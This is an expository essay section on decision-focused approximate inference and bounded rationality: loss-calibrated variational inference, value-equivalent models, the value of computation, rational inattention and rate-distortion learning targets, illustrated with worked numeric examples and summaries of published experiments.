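Suppose the plant is safe with probability 0.95 and near failure with probability 0.05. Shutting it down has a loss of 1. Running it has a loss of 100 if it is near failure and 0 if it is safe. Under the exact posterior, running it has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the operator should shut it down. But suppose she can keep only one of the two states in mind. Ordinary variational inference minimises D(q ‖ p), the divergence of her approximation q from the posterior p. This divergence is 0.05 nats if she keeps "safe" and 3.00 nats if she keeps "near failure". She therefore keeps "safe", expects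 no loss from running the plant and leaves it on.

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues judge an approximation by the act it leads to. Let R(a) be the expected loss of act a under the exact posterior, a_q the act that looks best under q, and a_p the act that really is best. The approximation's score is then:

d(p, q) = R(a_q) − R(a_p)

Keeping "safe" scores 5 − 1 = 4. Keeping "near failure" scores 0, the best possible, although it treats a 5% possibility as certain. The operator can't compute R because it uses the exact posterior, so she needs a substitute.

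### The algorithm

The algorithm first turns losses into positive utilities, U = M − loss, where M is a number larger than any loss. For every approximation q and act a, the following inequality holds:

ln Σ p(s) × U(s, a) ≥ −D(q ‖ p) + Σ q(s) × ln U(s, a)

The left side is the logarithm of the act's expected utility. The first term on the right is what ordinary variational inference maximises, and up to a constant it equals minus the variational free energy. The second term is larger when q puts more probability on states in which the act turns out well. A brain that minimised free energy could add such a term, but its aim would then come from decision theory.

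Lacoste-Julien and colleagues maximise the right side by alternating two steps. The first step holds the act fixed and improves q by fitting it to the posterior, with each state's probability multiplied by the act's utility in that state. The second step holds q fixed and picks the best act. The algorithm stops when the act no longer changes. As M grows, the relative differences between utilities shrink and the method becomes ordinary variational inference.

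This method fails on the small plant problem. With M = 101, the highest value of the right side is 4.564 for running and 4.554 for shutting down, both with the approximation "safe". The operator therefore runs the plant, although the left side is higher for shutting down (4.605 against 4.564). The right side is only a lower limit on the left, and it is much closer to the left for running, because an approximation that ignores the danger describes almost perfectly the states in which running turns out well. Increasing M further doesn't change the choice.

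The alternating steps can also go wrong when the operator can hold any probabilities she likes. Suppose she starts with the plant running. Multiplying by utility lowers the probability of failure from 0.05 to 0.0005, so the expected loss from running seems to be 0.05 and she keeps the plant running. This is wishful thinking, like the forager's about the berries. With M = 200, the probability falls only to 0.026 and she shuts the plant down. The simplified version that Lacoste-Julien and colleagues tested reweights the posterior more gently and would also lead her to shut it down.

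Morais and Pillow (2022), in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, found the same weakness in the fuller reactor problem, where a single bell curve approximated a two-peaked posterior. Loss-calibrated variational inference, ordinary variational inference and expectation propagation all left the reactor on. Expectation propagation builds the approximation from one simple factor for each observation. It repeatedly replaces one factor with the exact version and refits the whole curve to match the resulting mean and spread.

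Morais and Pillow added a utility factor to expectation propagation. The resulting curve shifted towards the dangerous peak and led to a shutdown. In their problem, shutting down a failing reactor has a higher utility than shutting down a safe one. If the two utilities were 1 and 0.5, multiplying the probabilities by them and renormalizing would raise the probability of failure from 0.05 to 0.095.

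Another remedy is to weight states by loss instead of utility. Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao (2019) analyse a version of this in *Asymptotic Consistency of Loss-Calibrated Variational Bayes*. For each act, it finds the approximation that makes the act's loss highest after subtracting a penalty for diverging from the posterior. It then chooses the act whose penalised loss is lowest. The method requires positive losses, so the last column of the table adds 1 to each loss.

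| Act | True expected loss | Score weighted by utility (higher is better) | Score weighted by loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the plant | 5 | 4.564 | 1.62 |
| Shut it down | 1 | 4.554 | 0.64 |

Under the loss-weighted version, the operator shuts the plant down, despite still being able to keep only one state in mind. This version can also make the operator too cautious. With many equally probable states, the operator would choose an act that always loses 3 over one that loses 5 in half the states and almost nothing in the others.

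### How large are the gains?

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues tested their algorithm on 100 simulated datasets, each with 15 training examples. The task was to label further examples as positive or negative, with a loss of 1 for a missed positive and between 0.05 and 1 for a false alarm. They compared the algorithm with expectation propagation and the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve to the highest peak of the posterior. In the results below, 0 means decisions as good as those from the exact posterior, and 1 means always making the opposite decision to the exact posterior's.

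| Cost of a false alarm | Laplace | Loss-calibrated | Expectation propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |
| 0.38 | 0.0025 | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |
| 0.19 | 0.0099 | 0.0084 | 0.0011 |
| 0.05 | 0.1891 | 0.1890 | 0.0033 |

Calibration helped somewhat when the losses were moderately unequal, but it made almost no difference when they were most unequal, which is where it should matter most. Expectation propagation does not use the losses, but it did better in every row. When Morais and Pillow repeated the experiment with their own method, expectation propagation again beat both variational methods by a wide margin, and neither calibrated method differed significantly from its ordinary counterpart. In these tests, a better general approximation improved results far more than aiming the approximation at the decision did.

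The decisions in these experiments were choices between two labels. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues extended the method to decisions that can take any value, such as a forecast of how often someone will play an artist's songs. They estimate the utility term by sampling the unknown quantities and then the outcomes those quantities would produce. They adjust the approximation and the decisions together.

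They also pointed out that adding 10 to every utility changes the calibrated approximation, as raising M does, even though it never changes the best act in Bayesian decision theory. Calibration is strongest when the lowest possible utility is zero. But many losses have no upper limit, and even when there is one, a few extreme cases can make it so large that calibration has no effect. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues therefore set M from the losses that ordinary inference produces, for example at their 90th percentile.

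They tried this on a standard model of treatment effects in eight schools, with a loss that penalised overestimates more than underestimates. Calibration reduced the average loss by about 1%, measured on the same data they had used to fit the model. They also tried it on data from the music service Last.fm, covering 1,000 users and 100 artists. Calibration reduced the loss on held-out data by 1–4%, but ordinary inference was about ten times faster.

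An agent calibrates because it lacks the computing power for the exact answer, so the extra computation that calibration needs is a drawback. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues found an extreme case in predicting a smooth curve from N data points with an approximation that uses only k of them. The ordinary version takes on the order of k³ + N × k² steps, but they found no way to compute the calibrated version in fewer than about N³, which is as many as the exact answer takes. With N = 10,000 and k = 100, the ordinary version takes about a hundred million steps and the calibrated version about a trillion.

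The benefit also shrinks as evidence accumulates. Jaiswal and colleagues proved that decisions from loss-calibrated and from ordinary variational inference both approach the best decision as the number of observations grows. Weighting the posterior by loss has the same effect as changing the prior, and enough data overwhelm any reasonable prior. If each reading from the plant is four times as probable in one state as in the other, a weight that multiplies the odds of failure by 100 has no more effect than three or four readings. They also simulated the newsvendor problem, in which a seller decides how many papers to stock without knowing the demand. With both methods, the chosen stock quickly approached the best one.

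The proof assumes that the approximation can concentrate on the true state as evidence comes in. This condition fails for an operator who can only ever remember one of two relevant facts and for an agent that has to act before it has much evidence, though calibration could still matter to both.

### Correcting the decision afterwards

An alternative approach leaves the approximate posterior unchanged and changes how the agent decides. In *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019) trained a small neural network to make the decision from twenty values that divide the approximate forecast into equally probable parts. Training aims to reduce the actual losses on past data, with a penalty for decisions far from the one that would be best under the approximate posterior.

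On the same Last.fm data, the network reduced the loss by 7–24% when over- and underestimates had fixed costs per unit of error. With squared errors it brought no improvement, whereas calibrating the approximation had helped a little. The researchers also tested the network on approximations that they knew were bad:

- With measurements of radon in Minnesota, they stopped ordinary inference early. The network made better decisions from these unfinished approximations, and its advantage disappeared as the approximations improved.
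- With a dataset on corn, ordinary inference failed badly in three runs out of ten. The network recovered nearly optimal decisions in all three.

Some of the gain on Last.fm may come from correcting the deliberately simple model, not just the approximation. The network learns from real outcomes, so it can compensate for errors in both. In a demonstration with an intentionally wrong model, which fitted a straight line to strongly curved data, a network without the penalty learned to ignore the model altogether. Better decisions are therefore not always evidence about approximate inference. The method also needs past cases with known outcomes, which an operator facing her first meltdown doesn't have.

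Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, developed a similar correction that works with any method of approximate inference. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) also fits an ordinary variational posterior first, then corrects the expected losses by importance sampling. This means drawing states from the approximation and weighting each one by the ratio of its exact to its approximate posterior probability. The agent needs this ratio only up to a common factor, so it can use the prior times the likelihood in place of the exact posterior.

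If the operator's approximation gave failure a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.05, about 10 of 1,000 samples would be failures. Each failure would have a weight of 5 and each safe sample a weight of 0.96, so failures would make up 50 of a total weight of 1,000, which restores the correct 0.05. If the approximation left out failure altogether, no samples would be failures, and reweighting couldn't correct the error. One of the paper's reasons for preferring the ordinary variational objective is that concentrating on the main peak makes the weights more stable. But that concentration is also why ordinary inference missed the dangerous peak in the reactor problem.

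*Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* (Plummer, 2026) provides a theory of how good an approximation has to be for a given decision. An approximation is adequate if the act it recommends loses no more than a chosen tolerance under the exact posterior. Plummer measures how far an inadequate approximation is from adequacy by the smallest divergence that would correct the decision. In the plant example, the operator should shut down whenever the probability of failure exceeds 0.01. Moving her approximation from 0.001 to 0.01 takes a divergence of only 0.014 nats, but no finite divergence is enough if she starts at zero.

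The theory also distinguishes two faults that a restricted family of approximations can have. The family may be unable to express a change in belief that matters for the decision, or it may express the change only by altering much else too. This distinction can help someone choose between families in advance. But the exact posterior determines which acts are acceptable, so the theory doesn't give a bounded agent an easier way to find the right act.

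The argument for loss-calibrated inference is sound, but the measured gains from calibrating the approximation itself have mostly been small. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024) restates the argument and lists applications to sampling methods, neural networks and expectation propagation. Demski was right that Bayesian inference has tools for favouring useful beliefs, but so far these tools have often improved decisions less than a better approximation or a correction applied afterwards.

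### Models that only need to be right about value

The same problem arises for an agent that plans several steps ahead, because it needs a model of what its actions do. Engineers usually train such a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, then use it to choose actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) called the conflict between these two aims objective mismatch. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* showed in simulated control tasks that a model's accuracy in predicting the next step doesn't always correlate with good performance when the agent uses it to act.

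Suppose the forager boils some berries and may end up well with clean hands, well with stained hands, or ill. Being well is worth 10 to her, being ill is worth −20, and stains don't matter.

| | Clean hands | Stained hands | Ill | Divergence of the truth from the model (nats) | Value of boiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | 7 |
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 7 |
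| Model B | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 8.5 |

Model B predicts far better than Model A, which is wrong about the stains. But if another meal is worth 8, Model B leads her to choose the berries and lose 1, while Model A leads her to choose the other meal, which is better.

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed training a model to reduce errors in value instead. A value function assigns a number to each state, and the training penalises the difference between the average value of the next state in the model and in the world. Since the agent usually doesn't know the correct value function yet, the method penalises the largest error across a set of possible value functions.

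The method's choice of model depends on which value functions are in the set. If the only value function is the forager's present one, Model A has no error and Model B has an error of 1.5, so the method selects Model A. Under a second value function, being well with stained hands is worth only 5, and boiling is worth 4.75 in the world, 6.5 in Model A and 6.125 in Model B. If the set includes both functions, Model A's worst error rises to 1.75 while Model B's stays at 1.5, so the method selects Model B.

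Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how this happens in general. One step of planning with policy π starts from a value function v and computes, for each state s:

(T_π v)(s) = Σ π(a | s) × [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and P is the probability of each next state s′. A model is value equivalent to the world, for a set of policies and a set of value functions, if this calculation gives the same result in the model as in the world for every policy and function in those sets, even if the model is wrong about everything else.

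Adding a policy or a value function can never make more models acceptable, and it usually leaves fewer. To see how many fewer, take a world with S states and A actions, in which a model contains S² × A transition probabilities. Each pair of a policy and a value function imposes one equation per state. With m policies and k value functions, none of which is a mixture of the others, the numbers that remain free are at most:

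S × (S × A − m × k)

For 100 states and 4 actions, the model has 40,000 probabilities.

| Policies | Value functions | Equations | Numbers left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 39,900 |
| 4 | 1 | 400 | 39,600 |
| 4 | 20 | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 40,000 | 0 |

Four policies are enough to cover every policy here, because in each state any policy is a mixture of the four actions. If the model must also work for 100 independent value functions, only the true model qualifies. An agent that has to be ready for every goal therefore gains nothing by aiming its model at value.

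An agent with one fixed set of rewards needs much less. Suppose the equality holds for every policy when paired with its own value function in the world. Then every policy has the same value function in the model as in the world, so the best policy in the model is also the best in the world. If the 100 states form 20 groups whose members always have equal values, at most 20 value functions can be independent, so the model has to satisfy at most 8,000 equations instead of 40,000. Such a model would leave out the veins on the forager's leaf, as Falkovich's claim about maps requires.

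In experiments on small simulated tasks, Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of the models and found that training for value equivalence led to better policies than training for accurate prediction. They also argued that the principle helps explain MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned Go, chess and video games. MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and good moves, and doesn't have to reproduce what the board or screen will look like.

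Value equivalence needs value functions to start from, but an agent that is still learning doesn't know its own. If it uses its current policy and estimates, it can repeat the operator's mistake. A model that only has to be accurate about "always boil the berries" can predict anything about eating them raw, so the agent may never find out that it was wrong to reject that option.

### What if the goal is unknown?

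These methods require a utility, but agents often learn before they know what they will have to decide. An agent can still use the methods if it has probabilities for the decisions it may face. The forager who could remember only one fact stood to lose 2.5 when eating if she forgot the poison, and 8.5 when planting if she forgot the variety. If she expects to face just one of these decisions, she should remember the poison only when the probability that it concerns eating is above 8.5/11, or about 0.77.

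Correcting decisions afterwards is more flexible, because the agent can train a correction for each new loss without repeating the inference. Another solution is to make a forecast from which an operator can correctly estimate her average loss for a whole class of decisions. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) studies forecasts whose estimated losses match the true average losses for every loss function in one class and every decision rule in another.

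A forecast can meet this guarantee without helping anyone find the dangerous plants. If 5% of plants are near failure, a forecaster who gives every plant a probability of 0.05 correctly predicts an average loss of 5 from running them.

The other objection is that an approximation made for one decision can be badly wrong for the next. The operator who keeps only "near failure" in mind makes the right choice about the plant. But suppose that before she shuts it down, the town next to it asks her whether to evacuate. Evacuating means a loss of 20 but would avoid a loss of 100 if the plant failed. The true probability of failure is 0.05, so staying has an expected loss of 5 and the town should stay. If she passes on her belief that failure is certain, the town evacuates, and its expected loss is 15 higher than if it had stayed.

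Part of the problem is that she treats a device for choosing an act as a belief. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) draws this distinction for a related family of methods, which update probabilities using a loss instead of the likelihood of the evidence. Such updating can be coherent, but unless the loss is the surprise of the evidence, it produces decision rules rather than beliefs. With other losses, the agent's preferences also affect how strongly it updates, whereas in ordinary Bayesian learning the model determines this.

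An agent can keep its beliefs separate from its utilities. Morais and Pillow's method stores utility in its own factor. Removing that factor leaves an approximate posterior for other uses, although the original decision still has some influence on the remaining factors. Correcting decisions after ordinary inference separates beliefs and utilities completely, but the posterior may already have lost information that the next decision needs.

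## How can an agent decide what is worth learning or computing?

Tailoring an approximation to a decision takes extra work, and so does correcting the decision afterwards, so a bounded agent must also decide how much work to put into each decision. James Matheson suggested in 1968 that decision theory could answer this question too, if the agent judged a calculation as it would a purchase of information. In the same year, Good independently proposed using the idea to control a chess program's search, and it later became part of his type II rationality. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then developed the idea into a precise theory and applied it to the board game Othello, with encouraging results.

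### The value of a computation

In this theory, thinking consists of acts that change only the agent's beliefs. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes it as a decision problem similar to planning over belief states. At each step, the agent can run a calculation, which has a cost and moves it to a new belief state, or it can stop and take the act that looks best. Only stopping brings a payoff from the world. The value of running calculation c in belief state b is:

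VOC(c, b) = E[max over a of EU(a | b′)] − max over a of EU(a | b) − E[cost]

Here b′ is the belief state in which the agent stops if it runs c and then continues optimally. The cost includes all the thinking until then. Stopping at once has a value of zero, so the agent stops when no calculation has a positive value.

In the earlier example, an agent chose between a safe act worth 5 and a risky one worth 10 if A was true and 0 if it was false. The probability of A was 0.6, and a test that was right 80% of the time raised the expected payoff from 6 to 7. Now suppose that A is something the agent could work out, such as whether its food will last for a journey, and that the test is a rough calculation. The agent should do the calculation only if the time and effort it takes, measured in units of payoff, come to less than 1.

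Computing a distant digit of π has negative value for this agent, because the computation uses resources and knowing the digit can't change which act is best. Logical induction gives no such reason to prefer useful questions to useless ones. Russell and Wefald's theory also treats the result of an unfinished calculation as uncertain. A logically omniscient agent couldn't have this uncertainty, because it would already know the result.

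### Why judging one calculation at a time can stop too early

The value of a calculation is hard to compute because it depends on everything the agent might do next. Russell and Wefald used a shortcut, which Hay and colleagues call the myopic policy. The agent assumes that it will run at most one more calculation before it acts.

This can fail if the agent can only run quick simulations, each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. A single simulation is worthless, like the 60% test in the earlier example, because even a negative result only lowers the probability of A to 0.5. The myopic agent therefore takes the risky act without running any.

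But two negative results in a row would lower the probability to 0.4, and the safe act would then be better by 1. This happens with probability 0.24, so an agent that runs a second simulation whenever the first is negative can expect a payoff of 6.24 instead of 6. It runs 1.48 simulations on average, so this plan is worthwhile if each simulation reduces the payoff by less than about 0.16.

Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic policy runs a calculation, the best policy does too, so the only mistake it can make about when to stop is stopping too early. They also proposed a less short-sighted "blinkered" policy, which considers running any number of simulations, but only of one option at a time. In a simulated problem with 25 options, it did better than all the other methods they tried, after they subtracted a penalty for the simulations.

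Under the best policy, the expected number of calculations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost per calculation. Learning the truth about A would be worth 2, so if each simulation reduces utility by 0.1, the agent should run no more than 20 on average. But it may run many more in a particular case. If a negative result is followed by a positive one, the agent is back where it started and should simulate again for the same reason as before. Stopping can't recover the utility already lost, so the agent may rationally lose more utility through simulation than the decision is worth.

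Simulating an act also differs from trying it. If the forager eats poisonous berries to learn about them, she falls ill, but imagining the meal takes the same effort whether or not the berries are poisonous. Methods for learning from real trials avoid options that look bad more than a simulating agent should, and they have no rule for when to stop. UCT, a leading method for computer Go, still used a rule from these methods to choose which moves to simulate.

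Hay and colleagues modified the Go program Pachi to choose the first move of each simulated game by estimating the value of information. UCT still controlled the rest of the simulated game. The program stopped when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a fixed threshold, and saved unused simulations for later moves. On a 9 × 9 board, with a basic allowance of 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of 1,000 games against the version that used UCT throughout. Stopping early and saving simulations helped less when the allowance was much smaller or larger.

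The theory didn't specify the penalty for each simulation in this experiment, so Hay and colleagues found a good value by playing games with several. Researchers have since applied the value of computation to language models, training them with a reward that weighs the quality of an answer against the computation used to reach it. These researchers also have to decide how much reasoning a better answer is worth.

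### Deciding how to decide

Deciding whether a calculation is worthwhile itself takes calculation. The agent could first ask whether that further calculation is worthwhile, but answering would take yet more calculation, and so on without end. Even the first step can be too hard. The conference version, *Learning to Select Computations* (2018), calls the optimal selection of computations intractable and proposes that the agent learn an approximate rule instead. The method uses the fact that the value of continuing to gather information lies between the value of one more calculation and the value of knowing the truth. In the example with the simulations, these two values are 0 and 2.

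Another response is to compare programs by their results, without requiring the agent to justify each choice. For example, we can compare four programs, supposing that each simulation reduces utility by 0.1 and working out the best plan for using simulations reduces it by 0.2.

| Program | Expected payoff | Expected cost of thinking | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the risky act at once | 6 | 0 | 6 |
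| Simulate once, then act | 6 | 0.10 | 5.90 |
| Simulate, and repeat once if the result is negative | 6.24 | 0.15 | 6.09 |
| Work out which of these plans is best, then follow it | 6.24 | 0.35 | 5.89 |

The fourth program chooses the right plan but gets the worst result, because it loses more by finding the plan than it gains by following it. The third program does best because it has the right rule from the start.

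This is the idea behind bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run has a higher expected utility in the environments it will meet. Russell and Devika Subramanian developed the idea in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, where they argue that such programs can be constructed and proved to be bounded-optimal. They also define a weaker standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does as well as the best program does on the original machine. Small differences in efficiency matter less under this standard.

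Bounded optimality ends the regress because the agent doesn't have to compare alternative programs itself. Its designer can do that, or evolution and learning can produce a good program without anyone comparing all the alternatives. A forager's brain could therefore be bounded-optimal if it always attended to bitter tastes and never considered whether this was worthwhile. This supports Falkovich's appeal to evolution to explain how a creature's priorities could be good, but it still doesn't favour predictive processing.

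The definition doesn't provide a way to find the best program, which depends on the machine. If each simulation subtracted 0.2 from the result instead of 0.1, the third program's net result would be 5.94, and taking the risky act at once would be better.

### Putting a price on information

A simpler approach is to penalize the agent for the information it uses, without modelling individual calculations. The economist Christopher Sims introduced one such theory, rational inattention, to describe people who have more information available than they can take in. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed a similar theory, information-theoretic bounded rationality, for bounded agents in general. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) describes both as applications of the same trade-off.

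Let p₀(a) be the probability that the agent would take act a by habit, and p(a) the probability after it has thought about the decision. The agent maximises:

Σ p(a) × U(a) − (1/β) × D(p ‖ p₀)

With natural logarithms, 1/β is the penalty per nat of divergence. The divergence is a natural choice of penalty because its total is the same whether a decision is made in stages or all at once. If the forager first chooses a hillside and then a bush on it, the expected penalties for the two stages add up to the penalty for choosing the bush directly.

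The solution is the softmax rule again, with the agent's habits as the prior:

p*(a) = p₀(a) × exp(β × U(a)) / Z

We can rewrite the objective as [ln Z − D(p ‖ p*)]/β, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the divergence D depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals p*. Softmax choice is therefore the best an agent can do for a given β, not just a convenient way to model mistakes.

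If the agent faces many situations, it can also choose its habits. The economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that rational inattention leads to the same softmax rule. In their version, p₀(a) is how often the agent takes act a across all situations.

Suppose an agent can decide what to notice about A, but each nat of information reduces its payoff by about 3.6 units. Its best policy is then to take the risky act 89% of the time when A is true and 33% of the time when A is false. Before this deduction, the expected payoff is 7, the same as with the 80% test, but the policy uses 0.17 nats of information, compared with 0.19 for the test. It uses less because it makes fewer mistakes when A is true and more when A is false, whereas the test is equally reliable in both cases. After the deduction, the agent is left with 6.38, which is still better than taking the risky act without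 looking. If each nat reduced the payoff by more than about 12.3 units, the agent would ignore A and always take the risk.

In rational inattention, an agent incurs a penalty for acquiring information, so it does so only when the information raises expected utility enough to outweigh the penalty. It therefore never acquires information about irrelevant coin tosses, unlike the active inference agent in the earlier example.

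Information is an incomplete measure of effort, however. An agent that considers all ten digits equally likely needs 2.3 nats of information to become certain of the right one, whether it is looking for the first decimal digit of π or the 87,653rd, although the later digit takes far more computation. Gottwald and Braun object more generally that the measure depends only on the probabilities before and after the decision, not on how the agent got from one to the other. When an agent is short of time, memory and energy at once, a single weight on information can't determine how it should divide its effort among them.

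The formula also needs the utility of each act as an input. If the agent can't observe the state of the world, it has to calculate a posterior to find an act's expected utility. The formula doesn't count this computation, so the model may leave out the hardest part of bounded reasoning.

The regress also returns, because maximising utility minus cost can be harder than the original problem. Gottwald and Braun suggest reading the trade-off as a description of how the agent behaves, so the agent need not know about the cost. For example, suppose an agent chooses between two acts that habit makes equally likely to come to mind. If it thinks of the better act, it always carries it out. If it thinks of the worse one, it carries it out a quarter of the time and otherwise starts again. It therefore takes the better act 80% of the time. The softmax rule gives the same probability if β times the difference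 in utility is ln 4, but the agent hasn't calculated any divergence.

### Two kinds of free energy

Researchers call utility minus a penalty for information a free energy, which makes it easy to confuse with the free energy in active inference. Both combine an average quantity with a measure of uncertainty, and both take their name from a formula in physics. Gottwald and Braun argue that the two free energies have different purposes.

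The first kind of free energy, called free energy from constraints, balances an agent's desire for high utility against its limited capacity for processing information. The second, variational free energy, measures how well a set of probabilities fits a reference function, such as the agent's model with its observation filled in. The agent has nothing to trade off in this second case, and uses the formula because minimising it may be easier than applying Bayes' rule directly.

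Minimising variational free energy gives the same softmax rule as before if the reference is p₀(a) × exp(β × U(a)). The two kinds of agent differ when the penalty on processing information falls to zero. An agent of the first kind then becomes an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. An agent of the second kind fits the reference exactly, so its choices still depend on whatever preferences and curiosity the modeller built into the reference.

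Active inference has to combine the agent's model of the world and its preferences into a single reference. Gottwald and Braun found two main ways to do this in the literature, neither of which follows from first principles. In one of them, the modeller multiplies the model by the preferred probabilities of future observations. This is a special case of control as inference, an older approach in which the agent conditions on success.

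The more popular method puts expected free energy into the reference. But expected free energy depends on the agent's predictions about future states, which the agent also fits to the reference. As it adjusts them, the reference changes too. Most implementations avoid this by ignoring the dependence. They fit the predictions for each plan separately and then choose between the plans. Gottwald and Braun point out that perception and action then minimise two different free energies, so the whole process is not a single inference.

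This supports Demski's view that a theory of action needs more than a theory of perception. It also means that free energy from constraints can't count as evidence for active inference, despite the name. This kind of free energy builds on expected utility and would make sense even if predictive processing were wrong about the brain.

### Choosing an easier target

Rational inattention describes an agent that can obtain any information it is willing to devote attention to. But a learner must gather information one act at a time, and it may run out of time before it finds the best act. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, therefore designed an agent that decides for itself what to try to learn. They used rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed to work out how far a message can be compressed for a given loss of quality.

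Their agent looks for a target action, which may be different in each possible world. The best target minimises:

(information needed to identify the target) + β × (expected squared shortfall)

The shortfall is how much less the target is worth than the best act. For example, suppose the forager knows that one of 32 patches of berries is good and the rest are worthless. In the good patch, one bush is worth 10 and every other bush is worth 9. The best bush could be any of 32. Each patch also has a bush at its entrance, which is never the best one.

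| Target | Information needed (bits) | Expected squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The best bush | 10 | 0 |
| The bush at the entrance to the good patch | 5 | 1 |
| The bush at the entrance to the nearest patch | 0 | 96.9 |

Of these three, the entrance to the good patch is the best target when β is between about 0.05 and 5. Aiming for it halves what she has to learn and loses only a tenth of the payoff. With a higher β she would look for the best bush, and with a lower one she would take whatever was nearest.

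The agent finds its target by alternating two calculations. It first averages each act's probability of being the target over the worlds it considers possible. It then gives each act a new probability in each world, proportional to that average times exp(−β × squared shortfall). This is the softmax rule of rational inattention again, with the negative of the squared shortfall as the utility. The agent repeats this procedure before every act, so its target changes as it learns.

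An agent that has a target action for each possible world can choose what to do by drawing one world at random from its beliefs and taking the target action for that world. Thompson sampling draws a world in the same way but takes the best action in it. When there are very many actions, Thompson sampling can keep trying new ones for a long time, even after it has found one that is nearly as good as the best.

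Arumugam and Van Roy proved that the new agent's expected regret over T rounds is at most:

2 × √(Γ × T × I) + 2 × T × ε

I is the information needed to identify a target, and ε is the square root of the target's expected squared shortfall. Γ is an upper limit on the squared regret per unit of information gained. The theorem's limit on regret holds for every possible target, so it is low if even one target is both easy to identify and nearly optimal. An easier target reduces the first term but increases the second, which grows faster with time. The theorem therefore sets β to T/Γ, and an agent with more rounds ahead chooses a target closer to optimal.

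They compared the agent with Thompson sampling on problems with up to 250 options, whose average rewards were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They ran each version ten times. With small values of β, the agent settled for a worse option, often sooner than it could have found the best one. With some larger values, it found the best option with less regret than Thompson sampling. An easier target can therefore still lead the agent to the best option, if β is high enough to keep it from settling for the second best.

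Arumugam and Van Roy chose these larger values of β with hindsight, after trying a range and selecting the ones that illustrated the trade-off. They also tested an agent that adjusts β as it learns, by estimating how much regret it must accept for each unit of information. On problems with 50 options, adjusting β helped considerably when rewards were either 0 or 1, but only slightly when they followed a bell curve.

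Choosing a good target doesn't guarantee that the agent looks for it efficiently. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, therefore replaced the random draw with information-directed sampling. This method chooses acts that keep the following ratio low:

(expected shortfall from the target)² / (information gained about the target)

The agent doesn't count information about anything else. It would have no reason to visit the pebble beach that distracted Kandemir and Çelikok's curious agent, because seeing the pebbles wouldn't help it choose a bush.

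In tests with 50 options, this agent did better than the one that drew worlds at random, especially when it aimed for a nearly optimal act. Compared with ordinary information-directed sampling, which always aims for the best act, it did slightly better when rewards were 0 or 1 and no better when rewards followed a bell curve. In these small problems, seeking information efficiently therefore mattered more than choosing an easier target. Arumugam and Van Roy suggest that their method might help more if the agent's prior were less accurate, since they had given it the correct variance.

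Rate-distortion targets also reduce what an agent must learn from the world, but not necessarily what it must compute. In the first study, the agent drew 64 possible worlds before each act and ran up to 100 rounds of calculation. With 250 options, that could mean updating 1.6 million probabilities. Thompson sampling draws one world and compares 250 numbers. Rate-distortion targets suit an agent that has plenty of computing power and loses a lot when it acts mistakenly, almost the opposite of the bounded agent that Demski and Falkovich disagreed about.

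So far, the method also works only for choices that don't affect later situations. In longer tasks, the target would be a whole policy, and the agent would have to estimate how far each candidate policy falls short in each possible world. Arumugam and Van Roy discuss ways to make this manageable but leave the problem open.

### What the designer still has to provide

Demski's standard Bayesian agent had no way to decide what to leave out. An agent can decide this using the value of computation or rate-distortion targets, both of which depend on its utility. These methods extend decision theory to thinking and learning without relying on predictive processing. They set a standard for good choices, but meeting it can take as much computation as the agent was trying to save.

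A designer also has to convert effort into utility. In the Go experiment, the designers found by trial and error how much utility to subtract for each simulation. In Arumugam and Van Roy's method, the designer chooses β, unless the agent adjusts it automatically. This method also squares the shortfall, so an act that falls short by 10 counts as a hundred times worse than one that falls short by 1, whereas a designer who cares only about average payoff would consider it ten times worse.

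The shortcuts an agent can find depend largely on its model, so these methods replace only part of the judgement that Savage thought people need to choose a small world. The forager in the last example could choose an easier target because her prior already grouped the bushes into patches. If she had treated the bushes as unrelated, she would have learned nothing about a bush's neighbours from finding that it was worth 9, and she could not have aimed for the good patch.

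## Do people learn and represent what their plans need?

Falkovich's claim about maps concerns animal brains, so theorems about ideal agents can't confirm it. Psychologists can test it by giving people a problem with more detail than they need and checking which details they took in.

### What people notice in a maze

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked 161 people to guide a blue dot through twelve on-screen mazes. Each maze had a goal, fixed black walls in the middle and seven blue obstacles whose positions changed from maze to maze. Participants could see the whole maze while they planned. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle.

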